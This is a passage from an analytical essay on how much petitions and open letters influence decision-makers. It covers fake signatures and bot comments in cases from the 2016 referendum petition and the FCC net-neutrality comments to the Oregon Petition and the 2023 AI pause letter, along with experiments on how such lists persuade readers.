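It is hard to tell from cases like these whether petitions change minds, because nobody knows what ministers would otherwise have done. A field experiment in Michigan avoided this problem by testing phone calls, a related form of pressure. In 2011 the state's legislators were considering a bill to require every school district to have an anti-bullying policy. The researchers Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly assigned legislators either to receive calls from constituents about the bill or to a control group.

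Bergan and Cole tested the effect of real calls from constituents to legislators. Staff working for a non-profit health group rang people in a legislator's district, asked for a registered voter and described the death of a Michigan student after an assault by older pupils. They then offered to connect the voter, free of charge, to the legislator's office to ask for a yes vote on a bill. Bergan and Cole planned 22, 33 or 65 calls per legislator, spread evenly over two weeks. Targeting legislators with calls raised their probability of supporting the bill by about 12 percentage points. The targeted legislators were chosen at random, so the difference can't be explained by friendlier legislators having more vocal constituents.

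That is a large effect for a few dozen phone calls, but it comes from one bill that drew little other campaigning, so the legislators probably had few other clues about what voters thought. They would learn much less from another 65 calls on a subject that fills the news, or on one where leaders enforce a party position.

The callers also differed from the people on an open list in ways that matter to a politician. Each was a registered voter in the district and could help vote the legislator out at the next election. Each had also spent several minutes on the phone, which is longer than it takes to fill in a web form. An open list of 30,000 names may include more of the legislator's voters than the number who called, but the legislator can't tell unless the organisers sort it by district. For a company, the nearest equivalent to a voter is a customer, an employee or an investor. A list showing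 that 2,000 signers pay for a product would worry its maker, whereas 200,000 names of unknown people might not.

Petitions from constituents also moved British MPs' votes, at least in the 1870s. Goehring and Hanlon (2025), in *Constituent-Representative Interaction Outside of Elections*, studied the campaign against the Contagious Diseases Acts, which forced sex workers near military bases to undergo medical inspections and let the authorities confine those who were infected. Parliament had passed the acts with almost no debate, so MPs had little idea what their voters thought. From 1870, the Ladies National Association held rallies against the acts around the country. Using a database of more than 300,000 petitions on all subjects, Goehring and Hanlon found that a rally increased petitioning nearby for several years.

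MPs whose constituents sent more petitions were more likely to vote for repeal in 1873, even among MPs who had voted the same way in 1870. They were also more likely to vote for women's suffrage, apparently because the petitions had changed their idea of what constituents thought about women's rights in general. The researchers found this influence only in the absence of elections, which fits the paper's theory that petitions matter most when politicians have no better way of learning what voters want.

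Goehring and Hanlon found no rise in petitioning at the rally sites beforehand, which suggests the association did not simply choose places where people already opposed the acts. It is harder to rule out that the rallies themselves influenced MPs, for example through newspaper reports, in which case the petitions would deserve less of the credit. The 1873 repeal bill failed, and Parliament did not repeal the acts until 1886.

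The present British site gives MPs some of the same local information by showing how many people in each constituency have signed. Jamie Stone, the committee's current chair, told the Hansard Society that a member who sees 2,000 local signatures thinks, "maybe I better go to that debate". Some debates are now standing room only. According to PoliSciData's summary of a study of the site by Jack Blumenau, MPs put more effort into petitions that their constituents support, but only within the limits of party discipline, and the link was stronger in safe seats than in competitive ones. If that is right, MPs aren't responding only because they fear losing the next election.

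### What happens to mass emails

Messages that take almost no effort to send get less attention. PoliticsHome reports that British MPs' offices generally deal first with people who need specific or urgent help. Some MPs try to write their own replies to policy questions but make less effort with mass campaign emails. In PoliticsHome's *I use AI as an MP*, the MP for Northampton South reports getting more than 500 emails a week, including template messages from charity campaigns, and now using AI to help handle them. The MP has also heard of colleagues who don't answer emails at all.

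None of this measures how much a template email moves a vote. An office that sends a standard reply might still tally who wrote in, and the tally could matter on a quiet issue like Michigan's bullying bill. But when an office has more mail than it can read, the thousandth copy of a letter will probably do little except add one to the tally. A campaign with a hundred willing supporters would probably make better use of their time by having each write a different letter that mentions something local.

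### The 2016 petition for a second referendum

A petition's signature count is useful only if the names are real. The best-known British failure began in May 2016 with a petition by William Oliver Healey, who wanted Britain to leave the European Union but expected to lose the coming referendum. He asked for a second referendum if the winning side got less than 60 percent on a turnout below 75 percent. On 23 June, Leave won with about 52 percent on a turnout of 72 percent. Remain supporters rushed to sign the petition, and Healey soon had reason to regret creating it.

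*EU referendum petition* (Yeung, 2016) reported that by the Sunday after the referendum, about 39,000 signatures appeared to come from Vatican City, which has some 800 residents, and another 23,000 from North Korea. Users of the message board 4chan posted screen recordings that seemed to show programs signing the petition automatically from those places. IOL noted that nobody could verify such claims, given the users' fondness for pranks.

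The security writer Cluley complained in *Automated bots bombard EU referendum petition with fake signatures* that the site was doing too little to weed out false signers. Email confirmation does little to stop a program that controls thousands of mailboxes. People noticed the fakes because the site published signatures by country, so anyone could compare the figures with each country's population. City AM reported in *Petition signatures quickly removed after fraud investigation* that the committee removed 77,000 names within two and a half hours of starting to investigate.

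Those false names were easy to find. A program that entered British postcodes would have left no such obvious trace, so nobody knows how many false names remained. They hardly mattered for the 100,000 threshold, because the final total was 4,150,262, and even if nine in ten of those names had been false, the rest would have been more than four times the number needed. They could matter more for the local counts that MPs consult, since a few hundred false names in a single constituency might look like a surge of support there.

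The fraud delayed the committee's decision but did not change the government's answer. UK Parliament's *EU Referendum Rules triggering a 2nd EU Referendum* page records that the committee put off its decision until officials had done all they could to verify the signatures. In the meantime the government refused the request, saying that Parliament had set no threshold for the referendum and that ministers had to respect the result. It would surely have refused even if every signature had been genuine. MPs debated the petition on 5 September in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where they cannot vote on such a motion or change the law.

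The fake signatures helped the petition's opponents more than its supporters, because they gave anyone who disliked the result a reason to ignore it. Jones warned at the time that people adding false names "undermine the cause they pretend to support". Some of them may have intended to, since anyone who wants to discredit an unverified list can sign it as a resident of Vatican City and then point out the entry to a journalist.

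Suspicion persisted after the 77,000 names were removed. When the petition to cancel Brexit took off in 2019, someone started another demanding an inquiry into bots and repeat signers. Staff rejected it, and their explanation in UK Parliament's *Investigate petitions with multiple signatures by one person or other countries* describes the checks then in use. Staff used automated and manual methods to look for bots, disposable email addresses and odd patterns of signing. They didn't tell fraudsters when an attempt had failed, which made it harder to learn how to beat the checks, but the public had to take the quality of the checks on trust.

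### Fake comments on net neutrality

A year after the referendum, Ajit Pai, chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), proposed to repeal the net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging extra for faster access. The FCC invited comments and received more than 22 million. Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press that the office of the New York Attorney General later found nearly 18 million of them, more than four in five, to be fake.

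About half of the fakes came from a campaign for repeal. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) explains how it worked:

- Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups, paid $4.2 million for a campaign to generate comments.
- The campaign hired six lead generators, firms that collect people's details for marketers. They were supposed to offer people rewards such as gift cards for agreeing to send a comment.
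- Instead the firms made up the responses, attaching the names of real consumers who had not agreed to anything. In all they produced 8.5 million comments, at a cost to the industry of about 50 cents each.

Opponents of repeal also submitted fake comments. The Verge's *FCC’s net neutrality rollback overwhelmed by bogus industry comments, investigation finds* covers the same inquiry, which found about 9.3 million false comments in favour of net neutrality and traced most of them to one student's software. The student invented identities, whereas the industry's contractors used those of real people. Checking whether each name belonged to a real person would therefore have caught much of the student's work but missed the industry's comments. Exposing both would have required asking the supposed authors whether they had submitted the comments.

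Four in five comments were false, so a small random sample would have been enough to reveal the problem, but the truth took years to come out. Josh Shapiro, then Pennsylvania's attorney general, called the comments "massive identity theft" and urged the FCC not to go ahead, but it repealed the rules in December 2017. BuzzFeed News investigated millions of the comments in 2019, according to its article *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"*. The New York attorney general's full findings did not appear until May 2021.

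The fakes probably did not change the result, because Pai already wanted repeal and the industry knew it. Fierce Network's *NY AG accuses broadband companies of fueling fake net neutrality comments* reports that the campaign's organisers hoped to give Pai "volume and intellectual cover", presumably for a decision he had already made. Under American law, an agency is also supposed to weigh the arguments in the comments, whatever their number, so in principle eight million copies of a weak argument count for no more than one, which would make the outrage over the fakes somewhat misplaced. But the industry would probably not have spent $4.2 million on volume if it had thought that nobody in Washington was counting. The firms also wronged the people whose names they used, whatever the FCC made of the comments.

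The attorney general penalized the contractors, reaching agreements in 2021 with three of them, including Fluent, which was responsible for about 4.8 million comments. Three more firms agreed in 2023 to pay a total of $615,000, according to Insurance Journal's *3 Companies Fined for Millions of Fake Comments to FCC* (2023). In the report, as quoted by Law&Crime, the attorney general did not find that the broadband companies or their lobbying firm had broken New York law, but said their conduct raised "serious concerns".

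### Messages written by AI

The 2017 campaigns were crude enough for investigators to unravel. In *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming*, Farrell and Schneier warned in 2021 that AI would be able to generate enough genuine-looking comments to drown out real ones. Language models can now easily write a million comments with different wording, local details and plausible spelling mistakes. This threatens comment systems more than petitions, because a signature contains no prose to imitate and the hard part of faking one is still getting the mailbox and the identity.

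British evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly about the volume of messages. In November 2025 the Labour MP Chi Onwurah complained in the Commons of "an inbox flooded with lobbyist spam and by Russian and Chinese bots", as Westminster Brief's *Technology* records. That was her impression, and nobody had traced the senders. Politicians have added to the volume themselves. Written questions to ministers from MPs and peers doubled in 2025, and Commons clerks blamed AI, according to The Spectator's *Parliament's artificial scrutiny* (2026). The questions had become easier to produce, but they came from identifiable members, so identity checks would have stopped none of them.

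Genuine campaigners will also be affected, because an office can no longer assume that a constituent spent an evening on a thoughtful, individual letter. Legislators may come to rely more on meetings in person and on callers they can ring back. Even the Michigan result may not last, since legislators in 2011 had no reason to wonder whether a caller was a machine.

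## Three scientists' lists that anyone could join

The firms that filled the FCC's inbox only had to make each comment look like it came from an ordinary consumer, but the organisers of a scientists' list present every signer as someone who understands the subject. Three groups have collected thousands of such names from people they did not know: opponents of a climate treaty in 1998, ecologists warning of a climate emergency in 2019, and critics of Covid lockdowns in 2020. Pranksters signed all three lists, but the false names people found were a tiny part of each. A more serious weakness was that many of the genuine signers were not experts on the question.

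### The Oregon Petition

In 1998 Arthur Robinson, president of a small research group called the Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, sent a petition to scientists across the United States. It urged the government to reject the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty in which rich countries agreed to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. It also said there was no convincing evidence that these gases would cause "catastrophic heating" of the atmosphere in the foreseeable future.

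The petition came with a covering letter from Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, and a manuscript laid out like an article in the academy's journal. Many researchers contacted the academy about it. The academy replied that it had nothing to do with the petition, that no peer-reviewed journal had published the manuscript, and that its own expert reports had reached different conclusions. Robinson said he had copied the format because scientists like to read it. Seitz later admitted that this "was stupid". Some people may therefore have signed believing that the academy supported the petition, and verifying their signatures would not have revealed the mistake.

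A bachelor's degree in science was enough to qualify, as Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) note in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*. Robinson circulated the petition again in 2007, and the total eventually reached 31,487. By the organisers' own count, 9,029 signers had a PhD and 12,715 had only a first degree. They came from these fields:

| Field | Signers | Share |
|---|---|---|
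| Engineering and general science | 10,102 | 32% |
| Physics and aerospace | 5,812 | 18% |
| Chemistry | 4,822 | 15% |
| Atmospheric, environmental and earth sciences | 3,805 | 12% |
| Medicine | 3,046 | 10% |
| Biochemistry, biology and agriculture | 2,965 | 9% |
| Computing and mathematics | 935 | 3% |

Only 39 of the 3,805 people in the fourth row gave their field as climatology, about one signer in 800.

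The false names appeared within months. They included Charles Darwin, characters from *Star Wars* and the television series *M\*A\*S\*H*, and Geri Halliwell of the Spice Girls, who was listed as having a degree in microbiology. Critics of the petition had added some of them to show that nobody was checking. Robinson admitted to a reporter that Halliwell's entry was false, and said that with thousands of signatures coming in "there's no way of filtering out a fake". A later look through the list found duplicates and company names. The organisers then accepted signatures only by post, but kept those already submitted online. They said they had verified 95 percent of the scientists, without explaining how.

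Outsiders could not easily repeat the check, because the list gave no employers or universities. *Scientific American* tried in 2001 with a random sample of 30 of the roughly 1,400 signers who claimed a PhD in a climate-related science, and identified 26 of them. Eleven still agreed with the petition, six said they would no longer sign it, three did not remember it, five never answered and one had died. Of the eleven, one was an active climate researcher, two others had relevant expertise, and eight had signed after only an informal look at the evidence.

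The magazine estimated that about 200 climate researchers supported the petition, which is roughly the result of scaling up three supporters among 20 replies to all 1,400. With so few replies, the true figure could have been anywhere from about 50 to 500. The sample was still far more informative than the search for pop singers. It showed that most of these signers were real people, that nearly half of those who replied had changed their minds or forgotten the petition, and that few had worked on the climate. These signers also had the most relevant degrees, so the other 30,000 probably knew less about the climate.

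Cook and colleagues also object that the signers amounted to only about 0.3 percent of the 10.6 million people who had taken American science degrees since 1970. This small share does not show that the other graduates disagreed with the petition, since most of them never received it. The organisers could not claim much from the number of signers either, because they did not report how many people had received the petition and thrown it away.

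The petition's wording was also a problem. A chemist who thought emissions were slowly warming the planet could honestly sign a statement about "catastrophic heating". Yet the project's website used the number of signatures as proof that scientists did not agree that humans were causing warming. Moshe Vardi's signature on the 2023 pause letter raises the same problem, because a count of names doesn't show which parts of a text the signers accept.

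The United States never ratified the treaty, which is what Robinson's petition had asked for. The petition gave opponents something to quote, but the treaty would almost certainly have failed in Washington without the petition. In July 1997, before the Kyoto conference met, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that would bind rich countries while exempting developing ones. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but did not submit it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

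### Mickey Mouse among 11,258 names

In November 2019 the ecologist Bill Ripple and four co-authors declared a climate emergency in the journal *BioScience*. Ripple had collected signatures from other scientists through a page on Oregon State University's website, and the article appeared with 11,258 of them. Readers soon found "Micky Mouse" of the Micky Mouse Institute for the Blind in Namibia and Albus Dumbledore, the headmaster in the Harry Potter books, among the signatories. Global News' *‘Mickey Mouse’ scratched from 11,000 scientists declaring global climate crisis* reported that the organisers removed 34 names and blamed an administrative error.

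Those 34 names were 0.3 percent of the list. The organisers said most of them were duplicates, so at most 16, or about one in every 700 names on the list, were something else. Few databases of this size have so few bad entries. Yet the cartoon character became its own news story, and climate sceptics seized on it.

They had some reason to. As with the referendum petition, the obvious fakes did not show how many plausible ones remained. Mickey Mouse's presence proved that nobody had read the list carefully before publication, so readers could not tell whether 0.3 percent or 5 percent of the names were false. The organisers could have responded by checking a random sample of signatures. If all 300 signatures in a sample had been confirmed, the share of false names would likely have been below about 1 percent.

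The joke was also much easier to report than the article, because a journalist needed only a screenshot to show that Mickey Mouse had signed. Confirming the remaining 11,224 names would have taken weeks of correspondence. Anyone who disliked the warning could now dismiss it by pointing to the fake signature, without disputing any of its 29 graphs.

At first, the organisers took down the link to the list and stopped accepting signatures, so sceptical readers could no longer check the names. They later reopened the list with a stricter procedure. The Alliance of World Scientists, the group Ripple directs, now tells new signers that their names may take several weeks to appear because each one "will first need to be validated". The list has still grown to 15,831 names from 167 countries.

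Validating the signatures does not show whether the signers are experts on the climate. The alliance accepts scientists from any discipline, including graduate students, and asks only that they "generally agree" with the article. A critic could therefore make the same complaint about this list as about Robinson's. But Ripple's campaign relied less on its total. By 2019 several independent studies had found that around 97 percent of publishing climate scientists think humans are warming the planet, so Ripple's case would have been about as strong without signatures. Robinson's project used its 31,000 names as evidence that there was no scientific consensus, so its argument depended on who the signers were.

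### The Great Barrington Declaration

The epidemiologist Sunetra Gupta of Oxford wrote the Great Barrington Declaration in October 2020 with Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard. It is named after the Massachusetts town where they met, at a free-market think tank. The declaration argued that governments should shield people vulnerable to Covid and let everyone else return to normal life, to build up immunity in the population. Gupta said that it had drawn out scientists who were afraid to speak.

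Anyone could sign on the website and be counted as a medical professional by ticking a box. Within days, the site's claimed totals were more than 16,000 scientists and medical practitioners and 159,000 members of the public. Reporters then looked through the names and found Dr Johnny Bananas. In *Coronavirus*, an article for the Independent, Ng listed Dr Person Fakename, Professor Notaf Uckingclue and at least seven doctors called Harold Shipman, the name of an English family doctor convicted of murdering 15 patients.

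The organisers replied that opponents had planted the names, which is quite likely, since a supporter would have little reason to sign as Shipman. But this is a weak defence of the list, because supporters could just as easily use the same form to pass as real doctors. Only the tick box separated the 16,000 professionals from the 159,000 others, and the smaller number made the declaration look like a dispute among experts. Ng quotes Bhattacharya as saying that the authors "do not have the resources to audit each signature". But the three professors could have telephoned a sample of 50 supposed professionals in a day or two.

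Bhattacharya also pointed to many letters of support from doctors and scientists. These may well have been genuine, but only the recipients could judge. Martin McKee, a professor at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, made the different objection that a clear majority of the British public supported the restrictions, despite the signatures. A poll of a thousand randomly chosen people is a much better guide to public opinion than a list of 159,000 volunteers, even if their names are carefully checked.

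The authors met Alex Azar, the US secretary of health, and Scott Atlas, an adviser to President Trump, on 5 October, just as the declaration appeared. The following week, after newspapers had reported the false names, White House officials still cited the declaration approvingly in a call with reporters. In March 2025 the Senate confirmed Bhattacharya as director of the National Institutes of Health.

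The list probably had little to do with the first meeting, because hardly anyone had yet had time to sign it. The declaration came from academics at famous universities and offered a scientific argument to an administration that already disliked lockdowns. In Britain, the health secretary, Matt Hancock, rejected it in Parliament that same month, disputing its claims about immunity and about separating the vulnerable from everyone else. Each government seems to have judged the declaration by whether it fitted existing policy. False names may have damaged its reputation among scientists and journalists, but they did little harm among people who were already sympathetic to it.

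That is a reason not to expect too much from verification. A letter's success with an AI company may depend more on whether its organisers can meet the people who decide than on how well its signatures were checked.

### What the Oregon Petition did to readers

Politicians who already hold a view can ignore a list's flaws, so members of the public seeing a petition for the first time are a better test of whether many signatures persuade people. Psychologists have repeatedly used Robinson's petition to test this.

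In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017) first showed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans six common arguments against climate science. The claim that scientists do not agree was both the most familiar and the most convincing. For their main experiment, they used the text of the Oregon Petition, with its source removed, as an example of that claim.

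They recruited 2,167 people online and asked them what percentage of climate scientists had concluded that humans are causing climate change. Each of six groups then saw different material and answered the question again. One message was a pie chart showing the figure as 97 percent. The short warning said that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics to suggest that scientists disagree, and repeated that there is almost no disagreement. The detailed warning criticized the Oregon Petition itself, saying that some signatories were fraudulent, with Darwin and the Spice Girls as examples, and that fewer than 1 percent had a background in climate science.

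| What the group saw | People | Average change in estimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A word puzzle | 360 | +0.4 |
| The pie chart | 338 | +19.7 |
| The petition | 392 | −9.0 |
| The pie chart, then the petition | 352 | −0.5 |
| The pie chart and short warning, then the petition | 363 | +6.5 |
| The pie chart and both warnings, then the petition | 362 | +12.7 |

On its own, the petition lowered the average estimate from 72 to 63 percent, with nearly the same effect on Democrats, independents and Republicans. When people saw it after the pie chart, it cancelled the chart's entire gain. People who had also read both warnings kept about two-thirds of that gain.

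None of the messages had a notable effect on whether participants believed that the climate was changing, whether they thought humans were responsible or how much they worried about it. Support for public action rose slightly, but only among those who saw just the pie chart. Reading the petition once seems to have changed what people thought scientists believe and little else, at least within the few minutes that the experiment lasted.

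The experiment cannot show that exposing false names destroys a petition's influence, though it is sometimes taken as evidence of that. The people who read about Darwin and the Spice Girls also read, in the same passage, that hardly any signatories were climate scientists. They had already seen the pie chart and then the short warning about the motives of such groups, and they had spent longer on the subject than anyone else. The gap of about six points between the last two groups could be due to the false names, the missing expertise or simply a second round of criticism. Because every warned group saw the chart first, nobody knows what either warning would have done alone.

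### Repeating the experiment

Other researchers have run versions of this study, with mixed results. In *Inoculating the public against misinformation about climate change*, a preregistered replication with 792 participants, Williams and Bond again found that the 97 percent figure raised people's estimates, and that estimates also rose when a warning came before the petition. But the warning protected people no better than the 97 percent figure alone. In *Combatting climate change misinformation*, another preregistered study, Maertens, Anseel and van der Linden (2020) reproduced the original effects and found that the warning still worked when participants saw the misinformation a week later.

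Five years later, *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) tested how fast the protection fades. The 1,825 participants read the petition immediately, about eight days or about 29 days after the warning. The warning had a clear effect at eight days and a smaller one at 29, when one of the two statistical methods gave only slight support for any effect. The warning and the 97 percent message were on the same page, so this study cannot separate their effects either.

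Cook and colleagues came closer to isolating expertise. Their warning explained how companies use "fake experts", people who seem qualified but have no relevant training, and gave the example of a cigarette advertisement claiming the approval of 20,679 physicians. It did not mention the petition or false names. *The effect of misinformation and inoculation* used a translation of the materials for a German audience (Schmid-Petri and Bürger, 2021). Results from the four studies with comparable figures are below. In the first two, the starting figure comes from people who then read the petition, while in the other two it comes from a separate group who read nothing.

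| Study | Starting estimate | After the petition | After a warning and the petition | Separate 97 percent message? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Linden and colleagues, US | 72% | 63% | 84% | Yes |
| Maertens and colleagues, 2025, US | 84% | 80% | 92% | Yes |
| Cook and colleagues, US | 55% | 45% | 52% | No |
| Schmid-Petri and Bürger, Germany | 77% | 75% | 79% | No |

The petition lowered estimates in all four studies, but the average drop was not statistically significant in the last two. The American study, with 392 participants, was too small to detect anything but a large effect. It found that the petition mainly influenced people who strongly favoured free markets, and that the warning removed this difference. The German sample was larger, at 629, but its members were highly educated and few of them doubted climate change, so fewer were likely to be swayed by the petition.

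Warned readers gave final estimates well above the starting estimate only in the studies that also told them the correct figure. When the warning dealt only with expertise, their final estimates were close to those of unexposed people. This fits Williams and Bond's result and suggests that much of the apparent recovery in the original experiment came from the pie chart. The comparison is rough because the studies used different samples and scales, but it should make organisers doubt that discrediting a rival's list is as useful as publishing good evidence of what experts think.

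The largest test of a warning about expertise was also discouraging. Chun, Durbin and colleagues (2024), in *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, recruited 3,007 Americans, balanced by party. Participants read an article about either a petition modelled on Robinson's or a similar one against genetically modified food. Each article made participants' beliefs about its subject less accurate, by about a tenth of a point on a four-point scale. Warning them beforehand about fake experts did not significantly reduce this effect.

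The same warning did make people choosier about what they read. When offered four climate headlines, 73 percent of those who had read the warning picked one featuring a reliable expert, compared with 64 percent of those who had not. But the warning may have worked too broadly. One of the reliable headlines reported that 90 Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine considered genetically modified food safe, and warned participants trusted it slightly less. The researchers suggest that readers took the laureates for another group of fake experts. This was a small effect on one headline among eight, so it could be chance. The readers' doubt might also have been reasonable, since a Nobel Prize in physics does not make someone an expert on crops.

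None of these experiments tested the effect of false names separately. To do that, researchers would need to show everyone the same petition and independently vary whether readers learn that some names are false and whether they learn that most signers work in other fields. Telling some readers that an auditor had confirmed a random sample of signatures would also show how much credibility verification can restore.

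The closest evidence comes from two online experiments, with 748 and 2,041 participants, that tested whether people find a tweet more believable when its author's account has a verification mark. When participants had never heard of the author, the mark had no significant effect on whether they would share the tweet or act on it. Most participants understood that a verified author can still be wrong. Readers of an open letter might likewise accept that every signer is real and still not be persuaded.

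Fake voices can still influence people who don't suspect them. In another experiment, a few forged comments beneath news stories shifted readers' sense of what the public thought, and most of the warnings that researchers tried gave little protection. Joke names are therefore probably the least harmful false signatures. They embarrass the organisers, but unlike plausible fake names, they also show readers that anyone can sign.

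### Real people and relevant experts

A signature is authentic if the person named exists and agreed to sign, which organisers can check with an email or a telephone call. It counts as expert if that person's opinion is good evidence about the question. To decide that, organisers must judge which fields are relevant, and opponents can always dispute their judgement.

The Oregon Petition shows that signers' expertise can matter much more than whether their signatures are real. If one name in ten were false, which is far more than anyone has demonstrated, removing those names would still leave about 28,000. Counting only people in atmospheric, environmental and earth sciences would leave 3,805, and counting only climatologists would leave 39. Even if Robinson had verified every signature, the petition would have shown almost nothing about what climate scientists thought.

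Short lists can be unreliable too. The Leipzig Declaration of 1995, another statement disputing the consensus on climate change, had only 105 signatories. According to Cook and colleagues, 12 of them (11 percent) denied having signed it, and many others worked in unrelated fields. That 11 percent is a far higher share than was removed from Ripple's list. Readers could not have found these names by looking for obvious fakes such as cartoon characters, so someone had to ask the supposed signers.

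Which test matters more depends on what the signatures are meant to show. If employees threaten to refuse work on a contract, their employer needs to know that they are real and work there, and their knowledge of military law hardly matters. Readers of a statement by researchers that a technology could cause a catastrophe need to know whether the signers have studied that danger. Checking could have kept false names off the 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI development, but readers would still have had to decide whose opinion on AI risk deserved weight.

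That decision is harder for AI than for the climate. Climatology is an established discipline, so critics could make their point by counting the 39 climatologists who signed. The danger from advanced AI depends partly on how models work, which machine learning researchers know best, and partly on how companies, governments and criminals will use them, which those researchers may understand no better than other people. Organisers of a letter about AI can resolve some of this doubt by publishing each signer's field and employer, so that readers can count the relevant experts themselves.

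## The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

The best-known open letter to AI companies came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. FLI approached hundreds of researchers and executives privately, then opened a web form to everyone else. False names got onto the list before the letter was officially public. They did some damage, but they aren't the reason no company paused.

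### What FLI asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, asked "all AI labs" to stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" immediately and for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The pause had to be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange it quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

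During the pause, the labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules, strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Work on smaller models and sales of existing products could continue. FLI also wanted developers to help policymakers set up new regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, fund safety research and make companies liable for harm.

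FLI based one of its arguments on a statement by OpenAI. The company had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased their computing power. FLI answered, "We agree. That point is now." But OpenAI had not given a date, so it could stand by its statement and still say that the time had not come.

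The letter's limit at GPT-4 was also hard to apply, and much less clear than the one in the 1974 letter on gene splicing. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023) suggested that the pause could cover training runs above some amount of computation. But the letter gave no figure, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation GPT-4 took, so a rival could not have known whether its next model would exceed the limit.

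It was also unclear what would end the pause. FLI conceded in the FAQs that the government measures would take longer than six months. One reader in an online forum discussion of *Pause Giant AI Experiments* declined to sign because no audit could yet prove a future system safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The reader argued that if the labs came back in six months with a set of rules, the labs could fairly ask why anyone who thought such rules impossible had signed a letter requesting them.

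### How the false names got in

FLI gave the letter to journalists under an embargo, an agreement not to report on it until a set time. Someone shared it on social media before then, when the form was already accepting signatures. According to the forum's readers, FLI published new names automatically, without checking them first, and deleted false ones as it noticed them.

Before the embargo ended, the names at the top included Bill Gates and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who seemed to be calling on his own company to stop. Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, asked FLI about them. Anthony Aguirre, then its vice-president, replied that both signatures were fake and that FLI had removed them and "tightened our vetting process". After the embargo lifted and the letter spread on Twitter, Altman's name appeared again, and the rapper Ja Rule's name appeared near the top.

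Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* lists two more impersonations, of Chinese president Xi Jinping and of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun denied on Twitter that he had signed. FLI soon removed his name, but one forum reader commented that the damage to FLI's reputation was mostly done, because LeCun had already heard about the false signature.

FLI then stopped displaying new signatures, citing "high demand" in a notice above the 1,100 or so names already on the page. It said it was still collecting signatures while its vetting caught up, and that the names near the top were "all independently and directly verified". Krystal Hu of Reuters separately confirmed that Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque, the head of the image-generation company Stability AI, had signed. Gorrell's only source for the signatures of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and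 the historian Yuval Noah Harari was FLI's president, Max Tegmark.

In the FAQs, FLI blamed the leak, writing that people had "incorrectly and maliciously" added names before it was ready to publish widely and that it had since improved its process. The leak explains why Altman's and Gates's names first appeared, but not why Altman's returned after the embargo or why Ja Rule's was there.

The leak could also have done little harm if someone had checked the names before posting them. A forum reader who had helped run an earlier petition, in support of the blogger Scott Alexander, said that two organisers had gone through the new names every hour or two, consulted each other about doubtful ones, and kept a number of fakes off the list. The same reader thought that checking emails might delay prominent signatories by 6 to 48 hours, which FLI could have accepted.

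### Counting the signatures

The published signature totals are hard to reconcile because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) kept collecting names that it did not display. Fortune (2023) and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* give early counts, and a signatory's blog post, *Call for an AI moratorium* (2023), gives a later one. FLI gave its own figure in a press release, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* preserves a copy of FLI's page from February 2026.

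| Date | Signatures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2023 | more than 1,100 | Fortune |
| 31 March 2023 | more than 1,800 | Reuters |
| 5 May 2023 | 30,000 | *Call for an AI moratorium* |
| May 2023 | over 50,000 | Struckman and Kupiec |
| September 2023 | more than 30,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| February 2026 | 33,705 | Longterm Wiki |
| August 2026 | 31,810 | Future of Life Institute |

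On the day Reuters reported 1,800 signatures, FLI claimed that more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed. It was probably counting people whose names it had not yet displayed. Vice reported more than 30,000 signatures in an article that seems to date from the letter's first week, which also suggests that many names were waiting to be displayed.

Struckman and Kupiec do not explain their figure of 50,000. It is most likely the number of forms people had submitted. If so, FLI had published at most about two-thirds of them by February 2026. The others could be duplicates, fakes or real people whom FLI never checked, so anyone who quotes 50,000 is counting thousands of names that FLI has not vouched for.

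The total then fell by 1,895, or nearly 6 percent, between February and August 2026. FLI does not explain the drop on the letter's page. It may have removed duplicates or names it could not confirm.

### What a famous name is worth

The chance that a name like Altman's on an open form is genuine depends on how likely such a person was to sign and how often pranksters enter such names. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 chief executives sign a letter like this one. If pranksters add the names of 20 percent of the other 980, the list has 196 false names and 20 real ones, so a chief executive's name on it has a 9 percent chance of being genuine (20 in 216).

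Now suppose that checks cut the rate of forgery to 0.1 percent. About one false name gets through, and the chance that a listed name is genuine rises to 95 percent (20 in 21). If *p* is the share who would sign and *f* is the chance that a forged entry appears for someone who did not, the chance that a listed name is real is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

When *p* is 2 percent, a name is more likely real than forged only if *f* is below about 2 percent. Reducing *f* from 20 percent to 0.1 percent would require catching 199 of every 200 forgeries. Email confirmation would not catch that many, but a message to the chief executive's office probably would.

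An obscure signatory needs much less checking. If 5 percent of computer science professors would sign and pranksters forge the signatures of one in 10,000 of the rest, 99.8 percent of the professors' names on the list would be genuine without any checking. Open forms are therefore least reliable for the famous names that reporters put in the first paragraph. FLI was right to verify the top of its list first, but it should have done so before publishing.

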